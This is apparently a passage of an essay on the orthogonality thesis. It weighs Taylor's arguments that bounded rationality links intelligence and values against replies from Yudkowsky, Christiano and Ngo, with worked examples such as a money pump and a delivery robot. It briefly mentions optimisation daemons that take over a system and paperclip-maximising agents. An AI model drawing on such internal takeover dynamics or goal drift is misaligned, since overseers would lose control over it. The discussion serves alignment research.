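1. Exact Bayesian updating and expected-utility maximisation are intractable in complex environments. Any agent of less than ideal intelligence therefore has only *bounded rationality*, meaning that it reasons within limited resources.
2. Bounded agents use methods such as Markov chain Monte Carlo and *reinforcement learning*, which is learning from rewards by trial and error. We can't assume that they have coherent probabilities or a utility function.
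3. The orthogonality thesis is about agents at nearly every level of intelligence, so it has to be true of bounded ones.
4. The ideal agent's free choice of utility function therefore doesn't show that bounded agents have a separate goal that a designer could vary at will.

These steps convincingly remove the support that the orthogonality thesis seemed to get from the scheme of inference followed by decision. But Taylor also tries to show that the strong thesis is false, and for that she uses a *money pump*.

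Suppose a man prefers a blue coat to a green one, a red coat to a blue one and a green coat to a red one, and will pay a pound each time he trades for a coat he prefers. If he starts with the green coat and trades it for the blue one, then the red one, then the green one, he ends up with his original coat and three pounds less. A more intelligent man would notice the problem and change his preferences. Taylor therefore expects intelligent agents to have nearly coherent preferences and unintelligent agents to have incoherent ones. Intelligence and values would then be correlated, contrary to the strong thesis. She thinks this also casts some doubt on the weak thesis, because incoherent values limit how intelligent an agent can be.

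This correlation concerns whether an agent's preferences are consistent, not what the agent prefers. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips can be as consistent as one whose only goal is to cure patients.

A sceptic commenting on Yudkowsky's page argues that defenders of orthogonality don't count circular preferences as goals because they already know that an intelligent agent couldn't have them. There may be other goals that an intelligent agent couldn't have, for reasons not yet discovered. The sceptic concludes that the thesis is a tautology if "any goal" means any goal a powerful agent could have, and probably false if it means any goal that nobody has yet excluded. Yudkowsky replied that excluding circular preferences doesn't affect the arguments that rely on the thesis, since a friendly agent and a paperclip maximiser would both still be possible.

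### Trading beliefs for values

Taylor next argues that beliefs and values are partly interchangeable. Suppose a farmer has to choose between rice, which does best in a wet summer, and barley, which does equally well in any summer. Here are two descriptions of her mind.

| | Chance of a wet summer | Utility of rice (wet, dry) | Utility of barley (wet, dry) | Expected utility of rice | Expected utility of barley |
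|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First description | 1/2 | 10, 4 | 6, 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Second description | 2/3 | 5, 4 | 3, 6 | 4.67 | 4 |

In the second description, she thinks a wet summer is twice as likely as a dry one, but every wet-summer outcome is worth half as much to her. Both expected utilities fall by a third, so she still plants rice. The ranking of any other crops would stay the same too, provided we also halved their wet-summer utilities.

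In general, for any positive function $g$ of the state of the world $w$,

$$\sum_w P(w)\,U(a,w) = \sum_w \big[P(w)\,g(w)\big]\left[\frac{U(a,w)}{g(w)}\right]$$

so only the product of probability and utility affects what an agent does. A weather forecast wouldn't help us choose between the two descriptions, because it would multiply both sets of probabilities by the same likelihoods.

In the second description, the same harvest of barley is worth 3 after a wet summer and 6 after a dry one, so the altered utility must depend on the world as well as the outcome. Taylor writes it as a function of the outcome alone, which works only if the outcome includes a record of the weather. If we insist that a given harvest is always worth the same to the farmer, we can reject the second description.

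Abram Demski, an AI researcher, considers that kind of restriction cheating. In *probability is real and value is complex*, he describes a more general trade called *Jeffrey-Bolker rotation*. He draws each event as an arrow, with its probability along one axis and its probability times its expected utility along the other. If two events can't both happen, adding their arrows gives the arrow for the event that either one happens. Rotating all the arrows together changes the probabilities and utilities but leaves every preference the same, as long as no probability becomes negative.

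In Demski's example, a traveller chooses between two paths without knowing which of two equally likely worlds she is in. In Left World, the left path is worth 1 and the right path −1. In Right World, the right path is worth 0.5 and the left path −0.5. She should go left, because more is at stake in Left World. If we start by treating both paths as equally likely and rotate everything by 30 degrees, left is still the better choice. But the probability of Left World becomes about 25 per cent if she goes left and 69 per cent if she goes right, as though her choice were evidence about the world. When a reader asked how that could happen, Demski agreed that it was weird but said that it follows from the axioms he was using.

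Financial traders routinely make a similar swap between value and probability, as another of Demski's readers pointed out. Suppose the probability of a crash is 10 per cent, and a pound is worth twice as much to investors in a crash as otherwise. Traders can get the right prices by treating a pound as always worth the same and the probability of a crash as about 18 per cent.

Taylor infers that if intelligence changes an agent's beliefs, and values are interchangeable with beliefs, then intelligence probably changes its values too. She considers this weaker than her argument from bounded rationality, and it has a gap. The algebra shows that different combinations of beliefs and values can lead to the same behaviour. It doesn't rule out an engineer storing the probabilities and utilities separately and changing one without the other, and it even assumes that any probabilities can go with any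 utilities.

Yudkowsky also describes a difference between beliefs and values that the algebra leaves out. An agent that thinks the sky is probably green can plan to check a sensor and change its mind, because it expects this to make its beliefs more accurate. An agent that wants paperclips has no similar reason to plan to stop wanting them, since it would then make fewer.

### Values inside a logical inductor

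Taylor uses logical induction, the betting market on mathematical statements, as a model of bounded reasoning. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements *undecidable*, with no proof or disproof. Two logical inductors can settle on different prices for such a statement, so they may disagree even after unlimited thinking. Taylor takes this as evidence against diagonality.

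But these prices also change as an inductor computes, because they have to become consistent with its other prices. There is usually no way to determine in advance which statements are undecidable, so it is hard to separate the prices that further computation will correct from those that will stay fixed. Taylor adds that researchers tried for some time, and failed, to reinterpret logical induction as ordinary Bayesian updating with a prior that the designer could specify at the start.

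She then imagines adding a symbol for utility to the inductor's language. As the inductor reasons, it revises its estimates of each outcome's utility, just as it revises its other estimates. Its values therefore change as it thinks, but they don't have to converge with another inductor's.

How much the agent's values change depends on what the designer specifies about the utility symbol. If an axiom defines utility as the number of paperclips that exist at the end of the year, the inductor has only factual questions to answer, and revising its answers doesn't change its goal. If the axioms hardly mention utility, the agent's later values will depend mostly on how the market happens to settle what they leave open. Human values may be closer to this second case, since people often change what they care about by reflecting or arguing. But the argument doesn't show that every possible agent's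 values are this open to change.

Taylor replies that even "paperclip" may not keep a fixed meaning. Agents that learn more physics describe the world in new terms and have to translate any goal they stated in the old ones. She compares this to discovering that a house has more rooms than you believed, connected differently. Matching the old floor plan to the new one requires distorting it, and she thinks that choosing the best distortion is a matter of preference. A reader objected that the lack of a good solution so far is very weak evidence that none exists. Taylor says she would change her mind if someone found one.

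### What the orthogonality thesis already allows

The weak thesis claims only that certain agents are possible. *General purpose intelligence*, a defence of orthogonality, argues that highly intelligent agents could exist with more or less any final goal. It explicitly doesn't try to show that intelligence and goals can vary freely, but its argument also covers lower levels of intelligence because anyone can make an agent less intelligent. It excludes goals that take five planets' worth of material to describe, or that take the agent five years to check.

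Yudkowsky similarly accepts that the theoretical agent AIXItl can only pursue goals about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and that it would be hard to redesign it to want large diamonds to exist. This doesn't contradict his thesis, which requires only that each goal be possible for some agent design. He also accepts that some agents' apparent goals may shift as they become more intelligent. Taylor could therefore be right about most bounded agents without refuting the weak thesis.

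The strong thesis is more vulnerable, but it already makes an exception for goals that are hard to achieve. Yudkowsky's example uses a *hash function*, which turns any data into a short string of bits that looks random. An agent might want the hash of the universe's quantum state to be zero as often as possible. It would make no progress, but neither would people if aliens offered to pay them to do it. One of Taylor's readers suggested that this exception also covers her point about logical induction, because if an undecidable statement affects which action best achieves a goal, the difficulty comes from the goal itself. Taylor replied that she was arguing against diagonality as well as strong orthogonality, but that doesn't answer the objection.

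Another reader asked why a bounded agent's goals should have to be tractable, since people often want things they can't achieve. A mathematician might spend her life looking for a proof that doesn't exist. Taylor replied that tractability was Yudkowsky's way of putting it and might be too narrow. She meant that an animal with a very simple brain won't be social, so it won't have a social animal's values, and that animals that can't do mathematics won't care about its beauty. The reader pointed out that this concerns whether an agent can understand a goal, not whether it can work out how to achieve it. It also limits only the goals of unintelligent agents, so it doesn't rule out a brilliant mathematician who cares only about paperclips.

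Yudkowsky's paperclip case is a good reply to the argument from intractability itself. In it, aliens pay a woman for paperclips. She still can't do exact Bayesian inference, but she makes a great many paperclips using the same approximations she uses for everything else. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use those approximations too. Intractability limits both of them equally, so it can't be the reason that one would be possible and the other impossible.

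Taylor basically accepts this case, but says that it relies on beliefs and values being interchangeable. Yudkowsky asks his readers to imagine a strange belief about payment instead of a strange desire. Taylor adds that more intelligent people would change their minds about which aliens were honest and what counted as a paperclip. The doubt about honesty applies only to someone working for payment, but the doubt about what counts as a paperclip applies to both agents and is her problem of translation again.

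Goal-specific approximations don't refute the strong thesis either. The surveyor who could store only one correlation needed a different approximation for each question, and a paperclip maximiser may need different approximations than a doctor does. This would be a problem for the thesis only if good approximations existed for some goals but not for others that were otherwise equally easy to achieve.

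### What an unusual goal might cost

A goal could be possible but still put an agent at a disadvantage. For example, an agent that wants resources for their own sake might be better at acquiring them than one that wants them only to make paperclips, and so might win any competition between the two.

Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* replies that any competent agent already has to pursue long chains of subgoals. To make paperclips on a large scale, an agent may need to control more matter, so it explores space, so it builds probes, so it collects titanium, so it lays rails for a cart. Each step must avoid interfering with the steps above it. Nearly all the thinking goes into the lower steps, which are the same whether the agent wants the titanium to make paperclips or just to hoard it.

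The page compares this with chess programs. The best ones search for the move that makes winning most likely, and protect the queen when that helps. They don't have separate parts that compete to protect the queen or control the centre whatever the consequences. An agent would do better to check every subgoal against its final goal than to create helpers that gather resources and never give them back, even if the checking took 5 per cent more computation.

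That reply explains why an agent would accept the inefficiency, but the inefficiency could still matter in a competition. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised this in the comments on Yudkowsky's page. Yudkowsky had proposed counting orthogonality as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95 per cent as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano wanted a stricter standard, in which the inefficiency disappears as agents become more sophisticated. He thought Yudkowsky's 99 per cent confidence was much too high under either standard.

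Christiano also estimated how much a 5 per cent handicap would matter. If two projects compete and each one's productivity typically varies by a factor of two in either direction, the handicap lowers a project's chance of being the more productive from 50 to about 48 per cent. He called this regrettable but far from catastrophic. He worried more about hidden losses, because he thinks it is easy to believe a method is 10 per cent as effective as another when it is really 0.0001 per cent as effective.

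Christiano thinks orthogonality could fail in a way that closely resembles the premise that feasible methods exploit goal-specific structure. If any goal can go with the same intelligence without extra computation, an agent must be able to carry out arbitrarily large internal computations that hardly depend on its goal. Christiano suggests this may be impossible, because beyond a certain scale a computation might have to reflect the agent's goal in order to serve it. Agents with complicated goals would then have to do at least slightly more computation.

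He also suggests that an agent may need constant effort to suppress internal processes that spread at the expense of its overall goal. Taylor has a similar worry about *optimisation daemons*, parts of a system that become capable enough to take it over. An agent with simple values might save some of this effort by letting its internal character change. Yudkowsky accepts that if some goals proved especially difficult to keep pursuing, that would count against orthogonality.

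### Is Bayes a law or a method?

Taylor's argument depends on the Bayesian ideal being a poor guide to bounded agents. Richard Ngo makes a similar claim in *Against strong bayesianism* (2020). He rejects the view that Bayesianism defines an ideal of rationality that should shape how we think about less capable reasoners, but he doesn't object to Bayesian statistics.

Ngo compares the ideal to Blockhead, a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined. It is just an enormous table listing what to do after every possible sequence of inputs. If the table listed the best action for any sequence that takes less than a million years to observe, Blockhead would act like a superintelligence for a million years. But we would learn nothing about thinking by studying it, since it only looks things up. He says the same of a Solomonoff inductor, which gets the right answers by, in effect, simulating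 every possible universe, and that is a different kind of process from reasoning.

Ngo also presents a dialogue in which Alice tries to become more like an ideal Bayesian. She asks Bob, a Bayesian, whether she should consider that a demon might be deceiving her, since the ideal reasoner considers every possibility. She also asks whether she should calculate her probabilities to as many digits as possible, and whether she should stop making predictions in advance, since the ideal reasoner can update equally well afterwards. Bob says no each time, and gives a sensible reason that doesn't come from the ideal. Ngo concludes that people use their intuition to decide which parts of the ideal to follow, and that they should judge each piece of Bayesian advice on its own merits.

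Yudkowsky had already given a kind of answer in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018). He distinguishes a method, which someone can carry out, from a law, which is true of every method. In his example, a woman in a maze can't take the shortest path because she doesn't know where it is. If connected walls join the entrance to the exit, she can get out by keeping her left hand on the wall. If somebody tells her that the next right turn is on the shortest path, she may be wiser to ignore it, since leaving her wall could make her circle a detached block forever. But there is still a shortest path, and comparing her route with it might inspire her to write an app that finds the exit faster.

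For Yudkowsky, Bayes' rule is a law of this kind, like Carnot's limit on the efficiency of heat engines. No real engine can beat a perfect Carnot engine, even though nobody can build one. Similarly, no way of updating can have a better expected score than the Bayesian one. The network trained on the screening clinic's patients got its lowest average penalty by answering 7.5 per cent, and a doctor there who said 45 per cent would do worse, whether or not she knew Bayes' rule. LessWrong's *law thinking* similarly describes the practical value of such laws as letting us judge approximations by how well they match a standard that nobody can apply directly.

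Ngo's readers made some of the same points. One sarcastically suggested also giving up thermodynamics and the analysis of algorithms, since both rely on infinite limits. Another replied that limits can mislead, so we should check that they work in each new field. For example, the matrix-multiplication methods that are fastest in theory are useless in practice. Ngo withdrew a quotation from Yudkowsky that he had criticised, agreeing that he had stretched its meaning.

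The two positions are largely compatible, but their difference matters for orthogonality. Carnot's limit applies to steam engines, which burn fuel outside the cylinder, and to petrol engines, which burn it inside, so we can't infer from it what parts an engine has. If Bayes' rule is a law in this sense, it limits how accurate any mind can be, but it doesn't imply that the mind has one part for beliefs and another for goals. The argument from the two-step scheme requires such parts, so it works only if the ideal is also a blueprint for how minds are built.

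Yudkowsky also suspects that there are laws about how to choose practical methods. The closest thing so far is Lieder and Griffiths' formula, which contains a utility function, so a law for feasible reasoners might not be neutral between goals.

### Possible, likely and replaceable

People who disagree about orthogonality are often discussing different claims.

| Claim | Does intractability bear on it? |
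|---|---|
| Nearly any goal is possible at nearly any level of intelligence | Hardly, except for goals that no agent could represent or pursue |
| A given way of building agents is equally likely to produce any goal | Yes, but how much depends on the way of building them |
| A designer can replace a trained agent's goal without making it less competent | Yes, directly |

The claim about possibility is close to the weak thesis. Intractability prevents every agent from being an ideal Bayesian, whatever its goals, so it gives no reason to think that capable paperclip maximisers are impossible.

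How likely a given goal is to accompany a given level of intelligence depends on how agents get the shortcuts they use in place of exact inference. If exact inference took little compute, a designer could build one all-purpose predictor and attach any goal to it. Real agents get much of their competence from evolution or training, and the same process usually shapes their goals. Natural selection gave social animals both brains that are good at predicting their companions and a desire for company. Yudkowsky reports that Christiano sees a significant probability that only some goals can remain stable in powerful bounded systems. One possible reason is that developers can adequately check only goals about sensory data, such as a reward signal. Yudkowsky treats orthogonality as separate from the claim that some feasible way of building advanced agents leaves the choice of goal open.

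Intractability matters most when replacing one goal with another. Suppose the delivery robot now has a second corridor. The old one, on the left, still leads to the red room 80 per cent of the time, and the new one, on the right, leads to each room half the time. Reaching the red room earns 10 units of reward. A robot trained by a common form of reinforcement learning might store only the average reward for each choice, 8 for left and 5 for right. These averages are enough for it to choose well without modelling the building.

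Now the robot's owner wants it to go to the blue room instead. The correct averages are 2 and 5, so it should turn right, but it can't work this out from what it has stored, because a stored 8 could mean either an 80 per cent chance of 10 units or a certainty of 8. The robot stores probabilities and values only as products, so its owner can't replace the values and keep the probabilities. A robot that had stored the probabilities separately would need only a new reward for each room.

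Both robots are possible, and each could have had either goal from the start, so the example is consistent with the weak thesis. But it shows that reducing computation can make a goal harder to replace later. Replacing the goal should be less difficult in an agent that has trained on many goals, since Richens and colleagues' theorem implies that its behaviour already encodes an accurate model of its surroundings. The agent would still have to use that model to pursue the new goal, however, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it can. Neither Taylor nor Yudkowsky reports an experiment that tested this.
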